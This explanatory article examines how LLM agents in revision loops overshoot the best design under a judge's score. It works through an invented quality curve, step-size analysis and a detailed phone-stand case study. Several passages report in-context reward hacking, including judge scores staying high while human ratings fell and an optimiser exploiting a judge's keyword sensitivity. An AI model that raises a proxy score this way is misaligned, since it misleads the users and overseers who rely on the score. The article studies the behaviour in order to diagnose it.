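# Over-optimisation in LLM revision loops: how an agent guided by a judge's score overshoots the best design

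## The revision loop, the judge's score and the meaning of overshoot

In a revision loop, an AI agent changes an output, a judge evaluates the result, and the agent uses the evaluation to make the next change. The judge is also a language model, or a vision-language model for visual output. Developers often use these loops when no automatic test can determine whether the work is good, as with the look of a web page or the style of an essay. The early rounds often improve the output, but an agent that keeps strengthening whatever the judge last rewarded can go past the best version and make the output worse. People loosely call this over-optimisation, and it is hard to diagnose because different faults produce the same late decline.

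### One loop and its four parts

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a loop of this kind in a March 2026 post on harness design, the engineering of the software around a model. One Claude agent, the generator, wrote a web page from a user's prompt. Another, the evaluator, opened the live page in a browser, navigated it, took screenshots, and scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. It also wrote a detailed critique for the generator to use in the next version. Rajasekaran told the generator that after each evaluation it should either refine the current design, if the scores were trending well, or switch to a different look altogether. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours.

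A revision loop has four parts. The agent is the model that makes the changes, here the generator. The design parameters are the settings it can change. A web page has too many to list, including its colours, type and layout, but other designs have only a handful of numerical settings. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026), for example, uses an agent to tune the solver settings for a 3D-printed phone stand. The judge scores the output and may also give written criticism. The history is whatever record of earlier rounds the agent is given when it makes its next change.

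In each round, the agent reads the task, the history and the latest evaluation, then chooses new values for the design parameters. Software turns those values into something the judge can inspect, such as a rendered page or a set of images. The judge scores the output against its written criteria and usually adds a critique. The system then adds the values, the output and the evaluation to the history. The user supplies the task and the criteria at the start, but their opinion of each new version does not enter the loop.

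Revision loops differ in how much history they keep. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) studied a loop that turns pictures of tables into HTML, in which the agent saw only its previous attempt and the judge's comments on it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied an essay-editing loop in which the writing model saw either one or three earlier rounds. Other loops keep the full history. The amount matters because an agent cannot go back to a version it no longer sees, and it can learn very little from one score about which of its changes helped.

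### True quality and the judge's score

True quality (Q) is how good the output is by the standard the user cares about. The judge score (J) is the measurable stand-in that the agent tries to raise. In the web-design loop, Q was Rajasekaran's opinion of the page and J was the evaluator's score. Rajasekaran tried to bring J closer to Q by giving the evaluator worked examples of grading.

J generally rose and then levelled off, and later pages tended to be better as a whole, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run. The designs also grew more complicated as the generator responded to the critiques. The criteria, which were in both agents' prompts, included a phrase about museum quality that pushed the pages towards a particular look Rajasekaran had not foreseen. But stopping early would have been risky. In a run for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished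 and fairly predictable landing page. For the tenth, the generator discarded that design and built a 3D gallery with doorways between the rooms, which Rajasekaran considered a creative leap.

A judge that grades well can still be a poor guide for a revision loop because, as Kim argues, the two jobs have different requirements. A judge that agrees with people on average may be good enough for grading many outputs. A loop needs a judge that can rank two slightly different versions of the same output, and that gives the same ranking when the comparison is repeated.

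A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. This general hazard is called Goodhart's law, and it comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks relied on statistical relationships between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. Those relationships broke down in most developed countries. In *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart (1997) recalled that the worst breakdown almost always hit the measure of money that the central bank had picked as its guide. He first turned this observation into a "law" in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference.

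Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, uses the term over-optimisation more strictly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert applies it to cases where optimising a proxy metric first improves the true objective and then worsens it. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does improve at what the metric measures, but the metric only approximates the goal. By that definition, a loop with a perfect judge cannot over-optimise, but it can still go past the best design, which is one reason to have a separate word, overshoot.

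### Why a loop with fixed weights still optimises

Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A revision loop leaves the weights fixed but can still optimise the model's output, because the prompt changes between rounds. In a loop with a full history, the prompt in round ten contains the nine earlier attempts and their scores, which influence what the model writes next.

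Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested how far this effect goes. They showed a model its own past answers, each with a number labelled as a reward, and asked for another answer without giving any written criticism. The instructions alternated between trying something new and building on the best-scoring answers. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, solved 90% of 100 puzzles at least once within 50 attempts. Repeated sampling without the history reached 49%, even with a checker to pick out any correct answer. The rewards were only GPT-4.1's own step-by-step guesses at how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, but raising J here also raised Q.

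Much of the improvement depended on the scores themselves. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Asking for a different answer each time, without rewards, also did significantly worse, so variety alone does not explain the gain. They then examined attention heads, the components that control how strongly earlier text influences the next word, in another model, Qwen3-32B. In 29% of the heads they examined, attention to a past answer correlated significantly with that answer's reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

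The 90% figure cannot show overshoot, because it counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt so far has solved it, and so it can never go down. This is a fair way to report results for a loop that keeps its best version, but it hides any late decline in a loop that delivers its last version.

Pan and colleagues had already pointed out that refinement changes none of the model's parameters but still optimises against an imperfect proxy, so reward hacking can occur. In-context reward hacking means raising a judge's score through the conversation alone, without raising true quality.

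### A curve for one parameter

Suppose the agent controls a single design parameter, x, and true quality depends on it like this:

Q(x) = 10 − 0.4(x − 5)²

The curve is an invention for illustration and does not come from any experiment. Its best value is at x = 5, where Q is 10, and it falls away equally on both sides:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
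| Q(x) | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

One could think of x as the boldness of a page's typography, timid at 1 and unreadable at 9.

The useful region is the range of a parameter in which moving further in the same direction still raises true quality. If an agent starts at x = 1 and moves up, the region ends at x = 5. Each unit step within it raises quality by less than the one before (2.8 points, then 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4), and the step from 5 to 6 lowers quality by 0.4. If an agent starts at x = 9 and moves down, the region runs from 9 down to 5.

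Overshoot means moving a parameter beyond the useful region, so that true quality falls from its peak. The new version can still be better than the one before the step. For example, a step from 3 to 6 passes the best value, 5, but still raises Q from 8.4 to 9.6. This is 0.4 below the peak, but someone who compares only the two versions will see an improvement. If the agent then repeats the step and lands on 9, Q drops to 3.6.

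The single curve leaves out interactions between parameters. Real designs have many parameters, and the useful region for one can shift when another changes. For example, a heavy typeface may suit a page only while the layout is sparse.

### Three causes of a late decline

Step overshoot happens when J peaks in the right place but the agent takes too large a step. For example, a jump from x = 4 to x = 8 lowers Q from 9.6 to 6.4, and an accurate judge gives the new version a lower score. Proxy overshoot happens when J keeps rising after Q has begun to fall, so a move from x = 5 to x = 7 lowers true quality by 1.6 points but still raises the score. Damage from rewriting happens when the agent regenerates the output each round and breaks things that were already right, regardless of the judge's feedback. The curve doesn't capture this damage, since x can stay at 5 while a table loses a column.

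Two observations help to separate them: how J changes while Q falls, and how the decline in Q changes when the same loop runs without the judge's feedback.

| Cause | J while Q falls | Without the judge's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Step overshoot | Falls too | The decline should go away |
| Proxy overshoot | Rises or stays high | The decline should go away |
| Damage from rewriting | Depends on whether the judge notices | The decline remains |

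Pan and colleagues saw the typical pattern of proxy overshoot when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, both wrote and judged the essays. Human scores dropped in the last round while the judge's score stayed high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. In one of its cases, the judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Nothing in the record of earlier changes pointed to this weakness, but the optimiser found it anyway, because repeating the right words raised the score more easily than being precise did. On this account, optimisation drifts towards outputs where the judge's score doesn't match how well the task was done, because the score is easiest to raise there.

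Kim ran the other test. The table-reading loop had lowered accuracy on a set of financial tables, so Kim repeated it without the judge's comments, giving the agent only its previous attempt and a general instruction to improve it. Across the 99 tables that both runs completed, accuracy with and without the comments differed by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the rewriting itself caused the harm. The comparison is imperfect because the agent also left its output unchanged more often without comments, in 84% of rounds instead of 54%. If anything, this makes the result more striking, since fewer rewrites did about the same net harm.

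A fall in J does not by itself show that the steps were too large. Damage from rewriting also lowers J if the judge detects it, and so may a growing prompt. Song and colleagues extended a self-revision method by 50 rounds on a writing task, and its coherence score levelled off and then declined. They attributed this to the growth of the prompt. It therefore makes sense to run the loop without feedback before blaming the size of the steps.

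J is also easier to obtain than Q. Every loop logs J, while Q has to come from outside, from human raters in the essay experiment and from reference answers in the table experiment. A team that watches only J can catch step overshoot, but proxy overshoot will look like a run that is going well. Rajasekaran's preference for the middle pages was an informal measurement of Q, and it cannot identify the cause by itself. Identifying it would require the evaluator's scores for the middle page and the last one, and a second run of the same length in which the generator revised without any critique.

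## A documented case: an agent tuning the settings of a phone stand

In a May 2026 study, Stewart and colleagues used a phone stand defined by about a dozen numerical settings. They had an AI agent revise the settings four times to make the stand look more like a branching tree. For one run, labelled B, they published the main settings at every round and described how the judge's score changed. The score rose, stalled and then fell while the agent kept pushing the same two settings in the same direction.

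### What the solver does

The agent designed the stand by choosing settings for a topology optimisation solver, a program that works out where material should go inside a block. The user specifies the size of the block, the supports, the loads and the amount of material, and the solver looks for the stiffest arrangement. For the phone stand, the setup held the bottom face still and applied a downward force along a diagonal, where the phone would lean.

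The solver, an open-source program called pyFANTOM, divides the block into small cells called elements. The stand began with 131,072 elements (128 × 64 × 16). Each has a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The solver repeatedly calculates how much the structure deforms under the load, then moves material towards the places where it adds the most stiffness.

The volume fraction, f, is the share of the block that the solver may fill. It started at 0.15, so 85% of the block had to stay empty.

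The SIMP penalty, p, determines how much stiffness a partly filled element supplies. (SIMP stands for Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization.) *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) gives the usual formula for the stiffness E of an element with density ρ:

E(ρ) = E_min + ρ^p × (E_solid − E_min)

E_solid is the stiffness of solid material, and E_min is a tiny stiffness assigned to empty space to keep the equations solvable. With p = 3, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but supplies only about an eighth of the stiffness. The solver therefore gets more stiffness from the same material by filling some elements completely and emptying others. Engineers typically set p to 3, according to *Sequential topology optimization* (2026), and the stand's p also started at 3.

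The filter radius sets a rough minimum thickness for members, the struts and arches that make up the structure, by averaging each element's density with its neighbours'. According to *CUDA Backend*, part of the documentation for the solver pyFANTOM, the radius is typically 1.5 to 3 element widths for a regular mesh, and larger values give smoother, coarser designs. Because the radius is measured in element widths, a finer mesh allows thinner members at the same radius setting.

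No setting controls branching directly. The agent had to find settings for which the stiffest structure would also happen to look like a tree.

### How the loop ran

The human designer wrote a technical description of the problem, looked at the first result, and asked for a more skeletal, branching, tree-like structure. After that, the system ran without human input.

The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba. It received the designs' settings, pictures of them from six sides, and the judge's scores and comments, and then proposed new settings. It could change anything the solver accepted. The researchers gave it no definitions of the settings and no guidance on their effects, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The judge was Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. The researchers chose a separately trained model to make the evaluation more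 neutral. Both models were far weaker than the best ones available in May 2026, so the agent's engineering mistakes may not carry over to stronger systems.

The judge scored each design from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. It compared the versions within a run, so scores from different runs are not comparable. The pictures left out every element less than half dense, so neither model could see this faint material, although it used up part of the budget.

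The other task was a cantilever beam with a single load, a standard test problem for topology optimisation. Each task had ten runs of four revisions. Stewart and colleagues called a run successful if at least one of its designs met the designer's request, so Run B counts as a success despite its late decline. Six of the ten runs in each task succeeded.

### Run B, round by round

| Version | Penalty p | Volume fraction f | Filter radius (elements) | Elements along the length | Judge's score |
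|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 128 | 3 |
| Revision 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 128 | 4 |
| Revision 2 | 7 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 128 | 4.5 |
| Revision 3 | 10 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 160 | 4.5 |
| Revision 4 | 12 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 192 | Below 4.5 |

The agent described the original as flat and plate-like, with few branches. It lowered f to open up space and raised the penalty p to 5. It justified the higher penalty by saying that this penalises thicker structures, but the penalty applies to partly filled elements. The judge raised the score from 3 to 4 and attributed the gain to a richer hierarchy. Because the agent changed both settings at once, it is impossible to tell from the score which change helped.

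In revision 2, the agent criticised the design for having thick, plate-like areas and a single dominant load path (the route force takes to the supports). It pushed the same two settings again. The score rose by half a point, the smallest rise the scale allows, and the judge was slightly less confident than before.

The study's text and its table of settings give different accounts of revision 3. In the text, the agent acknowledges that the design is already complex but asks for more, this time through a finer mesh and a tighter tolerance, the threshold at which the solver stops. The agent wrote that it would increase the tolerance but gave a smaller number. According to the text, the overall shape changed little and the score did not change. But the table also shows p rising from 7 to 10 and f falling from 0.05 to 0.03 in that round.

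The discrepancy affects how large the last step was. If the table is right, the agent cut f by a third in revision 4, the same proportion as in revision 1, and was taking steps of roughly similar size until one landed outside the useful region. If the text is right, the last step took f from 0.05 to 0.02 and p from 7 to 12, the largest changes of the run. The table is probably more reliable because it lists exact values. In that case, the agent missed a warning at the stall, when it had moved both settings by about 40% and gained nothing.

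In revision 4 the agent went further, and the judge scored the result below revisions 2 and 3. The run ended there, with p at four times its starting value and f at less than a seventh of its starting value. For comparison, the first worked case in pyFANTOM's *3D Topology Optimization Example*, a bridge, uses a penalty of 3 and a volume fraction of 0.1.

### Why less material helped and then hurt

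Optimising for stiffness does not in itself favour twigs. With plenty of material, the solver can build broad sheets and thick arches, and the original stand looked like a plate. With less material, it has to leave gaps between the places that carry the most load, and what remains looks like branches. Lowering f is useful in this range.

The region ends because every member needs a minimum amount of material. A member cannot be much thinner than the filter allows, and it has to reach from the load to something that supports it. When there is only enough material for a few such members, the solver keeps the main ones and drops the side branches. Stewart and colleagues say run B's score fell because the solver had only enough material for a few primary members.

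A rough calculation gives an idea of how tight the budget became. For printing, the researchers scaled their stands to 120 mm on the longest edge, which makes the block about 120 × 60 × 15 mm. Suppose that the thinnest possible strut is square and two filter radii wide. The material available would then make this much strut:

| Version | Material (cm³) | Thinnest strut (mm) | Total length of strut (mm) |
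|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.2 | 3.75 | 1,150 |
| Revision 1 | 10.8 | 3.75 | 770 |
| Revision 2 | 5.4 | 3.75 | 380 |
| Revision 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 360 |
| Revision 4 | 2.2 | 2.75 | 290 |

The block is 60 mm tall, so the last material budget would be enough for fewer than five struts from top to bottom, with nothing left for side branches. The early versions could have had far more thin struts, but the solver used their material for thicker parts. The estimate is also consistent with the tie between revisions 2 and 3, because the agent cut the material by 40% but the finer mesh allowed thinner struts, so the total length hardly changed. This reasoning treats the filter as a strict limit on thickness, which is only approximately true.

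The high penalty may have made the shortage worse. The filter blurs the edges of each member, so the outer elements are only partly dense, and a thin member is mostly edge. With p = 3, an element at 90% density keeps 73% of its full stiffness. With p = 12, it keeps 28%. A high penalty can therefore penalise thin members more than thick ones, which is roughly the opposite of what the agent believed. However, the setup included a sharpening step, Heaviside projection, that would have reduced this effect.

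High penalties also make the problem harder to solve. *Hole Seeding in Level Set Topology Optimization via Density Fields* (2019) used a different method, which tracks the structure's boundary as well as its densities, and found that raising the penalty made the structures more truss-like but also made them perform worse. Penalties between 2 and 3 allowed fine features and kept the calculation well behaved. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022) points out that any penalty above 1 also makes the solver likely to settle on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

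So the last stand may have been poor partly because the solver got stuck. Run B doesn't show how much was due to this and how much to the lack of material, because the agent changed the penalty, volume fraction, filter radius, mesh and tolerance together. One more solve with revision 4's settings, but with f back at 0.05, would help test this.

### An agent told to push further

The agent amplified its changes partly because its system prompt told it to. If the judge found the structure too simple, the agent was to suggest more aggressive changes. If the judge noted an improvement, the agent was to continue in the same direction "but push further". The prompt had no instruction for a design that was already good enough, and it never suggested a smaller step. Even after a score of 4.5 out of 5, the agent's task was to make the structure "significantly more skeletal".

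Another instruction told the agent to build on the best-scoring version so far, even if it was not the latest. This can help a loop recover from a bad revision, but in run B it probably had the opposite effect. Revisions 2 and 3 tied at 4.5, and the system broke ties by choosing the more recent version. If the table of settings is right, the agent therefore started its last revision from p = 10 and f = 0.03 instead of the less extreme p = 7 and f = 0.05, which had earned the same score.

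The judge's rubric was one-sided too. A score of 1 meant an extremely simple structure with very few branches, and a 5 meant an extremely complex one with a dense branching network and multiple competing load paths. The rubric covered appearance only, with no penalty for too much complexity or for a stand too flimsy to hold a phone. The designer had asked for something like a tree, and the most intricate structure is not always the most tree-like. In one of the failed runs, the judge gave its highest score to a final stand that looked disordered and lacked the organised branching the designer wanted.

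The rubric doesn't explain the fall in run B, though. There the agent pushed the settings so far that the stand became less complex, and the judge, which rewarded complexity, gave it a lower score. If the agent had managed to keep adding branches, the judge would have kept rewarding them under the same rubric.

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have influenced the evaluations. The prompts may also have influenced the agent's behaviour, though the agent might have amplified its changes without being told to. Runs with a neutral prompt would show how much of the escalation came from the instruction.

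### How typical run B was

Stewart and colleagues write that run B's pattern recurs across their runs: the agent quickly finds a few settings that work, amplifies whatever the judge rewarded, and eventually overshoots. They support this with figures on how the agents used each setting. The figures compare every revision with the original design:

| Setting | Stand: revisions changed (of 40) | Stand: average change | Stand: average size of change | Beam: revisions changed (of 40) | Beam: average change | Beam: average size of change |
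|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty p | 40 | +4.81 | 4.81 | 36 | +3.75 | 3.86 |
| Volume fraction f | 32 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 35 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Filter radius | 32 | +0.09 | 0.68 | 20 | +0.36 | 0.64 |
| Elements along the length | 34 | +131.8 | 132.7 | 0 | – | – |

These figures show that the agents relied on a few settings. They used the penalty most, and in the phone-stand task it was above its starting value in all 40 revisions. They also refined the stand's mesh in most revisions, but never changed the beam's. They both raised and lowered the filter radius, as one might expect if they did not know what it did.

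Stewart and colleagues interpret the small average change in volume fraction in the phone-stand task as fine-tuning, but the average size of the change was 0.08, more than half of the starting value of 0.15. The direction was also less consistent than run B suggests. When direction is counted, the average change was −0.03, which means that roughly a third of the total movement was upwards, towards more material, compared with about a tenth in the beam task.

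These figures don't count overshoots, because they measure each version's distance from the original and not the step from one version to the next. In run B, p was 2, 4, 7 and 9 above its starting value, which counts as four increases averaging 5.5. An agent that jumped to 9 above the starting value and then backed off to 7, 4 and 2 above it would have produced the same count and average, even though it raised p once and then lowered it three times.

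The histories of individual runs are better evidence. At least three of the six successful phone-stand runs, including B, ended on a version worse than an earlier one, while two others recovered from a bad revision. Even so, the stand's mean judge score rose from 2.5 for the original to 3.5 for the last revision. The beam's mean score fell from 3.3 to 3.1.

### Whether the last stand was really worse

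Stewart and colleagues thought the final stand in run B still met the designer's request. This does not rule out overshoot, because a design can meet a request and still be worse than the previous version. But it means the evidence for a decline comes mainly from the judge, and the judge was notably less confident about this evaluation.

If the judge was right, run B looks like step overshoot, since the score fell along with the quality. Damage from rewriting is unlikely to be the cause, because the solver computes each stand from its settings. The agent never has to copy out the previous shape, so it cannot spoil it by accident.

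Whether the judge was right is harder to say. Four people rated every design under the same instructions as the judge. Each task had 50 designs (ten runs of five versions), which gives 200 pairs of one human score and one judge score. The table compares those pairs with the range of agreement between the people themselves:

| Measure | Stand: judge and people | Stand: between people | Beam: judge and people | Beam: between people |
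|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32% | 40–66% | 20% | 40–46% |
| Within one point | 72% | 84–96% | 68% | 80–98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.138 | 0.24–0.58 | −0.062 | 0.22–0.32 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. For the stand, the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced matching scores about 21% of the time, and the judge's scores matched the human scores 32% of the time. For the beam, the figures imply about 25% by chance, and the judge's scores matched 20% of the time. People also disagreed about these designs, but in both tasks even the two people who agreed least with each other agreed more than the judge did with people.

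Stewart and colleagues are more favourable, suggesting that the judge came close enough to the human range on the stand to serve as a fifth rater. They also point out that its average scores were close to people's: 3.04 against 3.15 for the stand, and 3.00 against 2.97 for the beam. But similar averages don't show that the judge can rank similar versions, which is what Kim argued a loop needs. For the beam, the averages were almost identical, yet agreement on individual designs was no better than chance. People's scores for the beam also improved over the revisions, while the judge's stayed roughly level.

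Part of the problem was that the judge gave scores from 2 to 4 in 89% of cases, while people used 1 and 5 more often. For the beam, the most common mismatch was a 2 from a person and a 3 from the judge, which occurred in 31 of the 200 pairs. This clustering in the middle inflates the judge's "within one point" result, since a judge that gave everything a 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4. It also weakens the signal in a revision loop, because good and bad revisions get similar scores.

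Kappa, however, may be too harsh a test. In its plain form, it treats a near miss as a complete miss. The rubric allowed half points, and the judge gave them in run B, but the comparison treats both sides as using whole numbers, and a 4.5 can't match a whole number without rounding. A judge that always scored one point too high would also get a poor kappa, although it would rank the designs correctly and could guide a loop quite well.

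The four raters scored all five versions from run B, but the agreement figures pool the ten runs of each task. The figures therefore don't show whether people ranked these versions in the same order as the judge, and in particular whether people also preferred revisions 2 and 3 to revision 4.

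## Overshoot when the judge is right: steps that are too large

Even if the judge is perfect, so that J equals Q at every setting, an agent can push a design past its best version, because a version's score doesn't indicate how far it is from the best one. Run B of the phone stand is an example of this if its judge was right about the last revision.

### An agent that enlarges its steps

On the curve from the first section, Q(x) = 10 − 0.4(x − 5)², an agent starts at x = 0, where quality is 0. Its first step is 1, and after each success it makes the next step 1.5 times as large as the last.

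| Round | Step | x | Q | Change in Q | Change per unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | +3.9 | +2.6 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 9.98 | +2.5 | +1.1 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 8.125 | 6.1 | −3.9 | −1.2 |

After round 3 the agent is a quarter of a unit from the best design, and it then takes its largest step so far. An agent that only compares each version's score with the previous one gets no warning. When there is a single peak, scores keep rising on the near side, so the first fall can only come from a design beyond the peak. A search that stops only on a fall must therefore try at least one such design, which is a normal part of searching. The harm comes from landing far beyond the peak, or from delivering that version to the user.

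A step that crosses the peak can still raise quality, as the step from 3 to 6 did earlier. If the agent's first step is 1.2, this happens in round 3, when the agent reaches x = 5.7. It counts that step as a success, enlarges the step size again and lands on x = 9.75, where quality is 1.0.

Under this rule, each new step equals half the distance covered so far plus the first step, so after a long run of successes the next step can overshoot the peak by a wide margin. With constant steps of 1, the agent would have reached the peak in round 5, and its score would have dropped only to 9.6 in round 6. With growing steps, it got close to the peak two rounds sooner, which is the reason to use such a rule.

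The shrinking gains could have warned the agent that it was nearing the peak. The gain per unit fell from 3.6 on the first step to 2.6 on the second. The midpoints of those steps are 0.5 and 1.75, so the slope is falling by 0.8 per unit and will reach zero at x = 5. An agent that assumed a parabola could therefore have found the peak after two rounds. But if the judge rounded its scores to the nearest half point, the same calculation would put the peak at 5.75, and real quality curves may not be parabolas.

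Language models also make mistakes in this kind of calculation when they work without tools. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) found that models often proposed solutions with roughly the right structure but could not reliably do the exact arithmetic or stay within strict limits. An agent that can run code could fit the curve in a few lines if its developer asked it to.

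### How large a step can safely be

Gradient ascent is the standard method for climbing such a curve. In each round it moves x by the slope of the curve multiplied by a step size, k:

x_new = x + k × Q′(x), where Q′(x) = −0.8(x − 5)

Subtracting 5 from both sides gives the distance from the peak:

x_new − 5 = (1 − 0.8k)(x − 5)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance by the same factor, 1 − 0.8k. These are the first few rounds from x = 0:

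| Step size k | Factor | x | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0, 2, 3.2, 3.9 | 0, 6.4, 8.7, 9.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 10, 10, 10 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0, 8, 3.2, 6.1 | 0, 6.4, 8.7, 9.5 |
| 2.5 | −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0, 12, −4.8, 18.7 | 0, −9.6, −28.4, −65.3 |

When k is below 1.25, x approaches the peak without crossing it, and at exactly 1.25 it reaches the peak in one round. Between 1.25 and 2.5, x crosses the peak every round but lands closer to it each time. Above 2.5, it lands further away each time. For a parabola whose slope changes at a rate c, here 0.8, the two limits are 1/c and 2/c, so a sharper peak needs smaller steps.

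The scores for k = 0.5 and k = 2 are identical, although the second agent swings across the peak in every round. Only the settings show this difference between the two agents.

Quality also can't rise for several rounds and then fall with a fixed k on this curve, because it either rises every round, stays level or falls every round. Gradient ascent shortens its steps as the slope flattens near the peak, whereas the enlarging agent lengthened them. A late decline under a perfect judge therefore needs something more than a large k, such as steps that don't shrink near the peak or a peak much sharper than the slope leading up to it.

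An agent that works in words has no k. It writes the new value directly, such as a volume fraction of 0.02. However the agent picks its step, a step towards a symmetric peak at distance d raises quality only if it is shorter than 2d. At x = 4.75 the limit was 0.5, and the agent moved 3.375. The limit shrinks as the design improves, so an agent that keeps making changes of the same size will eventually exceed it. Sharpness still matters too, since a 30% change may be harmless for a setting with a broad peak but ruinous for one with a sharp peak.

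The agent loses the automatic shortening of steps and the guarantee that small enough steps will converge. *Feedback Descent* (2025), a method that improves text by comparing pairs of versions, acknowledges that written feedback is approximate, sometimes contradictory, and doesn't provide that guarantee. The method still produced consistent improvements on its tasks, so rough directions can be good enough.

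### What enlarges steps in practice

Written feedback usually indicates what to change but not by how much. In one example from *Feedback Descent*, an agent told to give a drawing a more defined horn shape has to guess how much more defined to make it. In *DLPO*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied prompt optimisation, in which one model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another. They saw prompts that looked entirely different after a single update. They blamed methods that ignore the size of a change, so they capped the number of sentences the rewriting model could alter per round.

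Feedback also gets worse when there is little left to fix. *STEVE* (2026) compared two kinds of single-round prompt revision on three reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy improved significantly when revisions were based on questions the model got wrong, but dropped sharply when they were based on questions it got right. The proposed explanation is that a critic finds no useful lesson in a correct answer, so the change it suggests is close to random. Near a peak the right step is almost zero, so a random change is likely to be too large. *TextGrad* (2024), a software framework for improving text through written feedback, instructs its critic to give no feedback on text that already works well. The phone-stand prompts did not include this instruction.

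Moving several parameters together can make a step larger than it looks. Suppose quality depends on the sum of two settings:

Q = 10 − 0.4(x + y − 5)²

Gradient ascent on x alone, or on y alone, converges for any k below 2.5. If the agent moves both, the sum changes by twice as much, so k must be below 1.25. An agent that finds a safe step for each setting separately can therefore overshoot when it combines them. In the phone stand, lowering the volume fraction and raising the penalty may have added up this way, since both can work against thin members.

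When an agent changes several parameters at once, it can also credit the wrong one for a better score. In another phone-stand run, labelled C, Stewart and colleagues describe an agent that lowered the volume fraction, raised the penalty and raised the filter radius from 2 to 3. It believed that a larger radius would give thinner members, when in fact it gives thicker ones. The score still rose from 2 to 4, so the agent raised the radius to 3.5 and then 3.75, and both versions scored 3. The judge may have been right every time, because two good changes can outweigh a bad one. Stewart and colleagues blame the radius for the decline, but the agent had also raised the volume fraction from 0.10 to 0.15 and then lowered it to 0.12, which could explain some of the decline.

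A plateau in the score can have the same effect as praise. In run E the score stayed at 4 for two revisions. The agent then tripled the volume fraction from 0.05 to 0.15, cut the filter radius from 1.5 to 1.0, doubled the mesh resolution in every direction and halved the stiffness of the material, among other changes. The branching disappeared and the score fell to 1. Stewart and colleagues attribute the drastic revision to pressure from the plateau. But an accurate judge should give flat scores near a peak. On the example curve, x = 4.5 and x = 5.5 both have a quality of 9.9. An agent that responds to a flat score with bolder changes will take its biggest steps where they are most likely to make the design worse.

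Finally, large steps work better in a short run. From x = 0, gradient ascent with k = 0.1 reaches a quality of 4.9 after four rounds, while k = 0.5 reaches 9.8. A developer who allows four revisions, as in the phone-stand study, therefore has a good reason to ask for substantial changes early on, but that request becomes a problem if it still applies in round four.

### Whether written feedback behaves like a gradient

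*TextGrad* bases its method on an analogy with neural network training. The text corresponds to the network's weights, the evaluation to the error, an LLM's advice on improving the text to the gradient, and each rewrite to a step. If the analogy held closely, the step-size condition would apply more or less directly to revision loops.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient analogy and found that it mostly doesn't hold. They point out that step size has no counterpart in the analogy. In their main experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved prompts for graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Each run made ten updates, each based on three training questions. Setups that always adopted the new prompt had 30 runs each, while setups that adopted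 it only if it scored better on a separate set of questions had five each.

The most informative experiment gave the optimiser wrong answers to the training questions. A real gradient calculated from wrong answers would point the wrong way, but test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out did lower accuracy on the liar puzzles. In another experiment, Melcer and colleagues replaced the chain of gradient-like requests with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did significantly better only on the liar puzzles.

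They also ran the loop for 100 updates. Accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same as after ten updates, whereas gradient training would normally keep improving it. When the training answers were consistently wrong, training didn't produce prompts that reproduced them either.

Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly yields general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which doesn't depend on the answers. One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles included an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer. The instruction was wrong for some puzzles and came from a critic's mistaken evaluation, but it raised accuracy because the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". A follow-up on the same puzzles suggests that finding such prompts takes some luck. Results improved significantly when each update produced five candidates and kept the best if it beat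 the current prompt, but not when each update produced one candidate and kept it only if it was better.

These experiments used one model, and most could reliably detect only large effects. A prompt also differs from a phone stand, which has a volume fraction that can be too low or too high. Still, the experiments suggest one reason step sizes are hard to control in text. Melcer and colleagues note that recent models write a fairly complex prompt at the first update. If that update covers most of the distance, a theory about many small steps explains little of the process.

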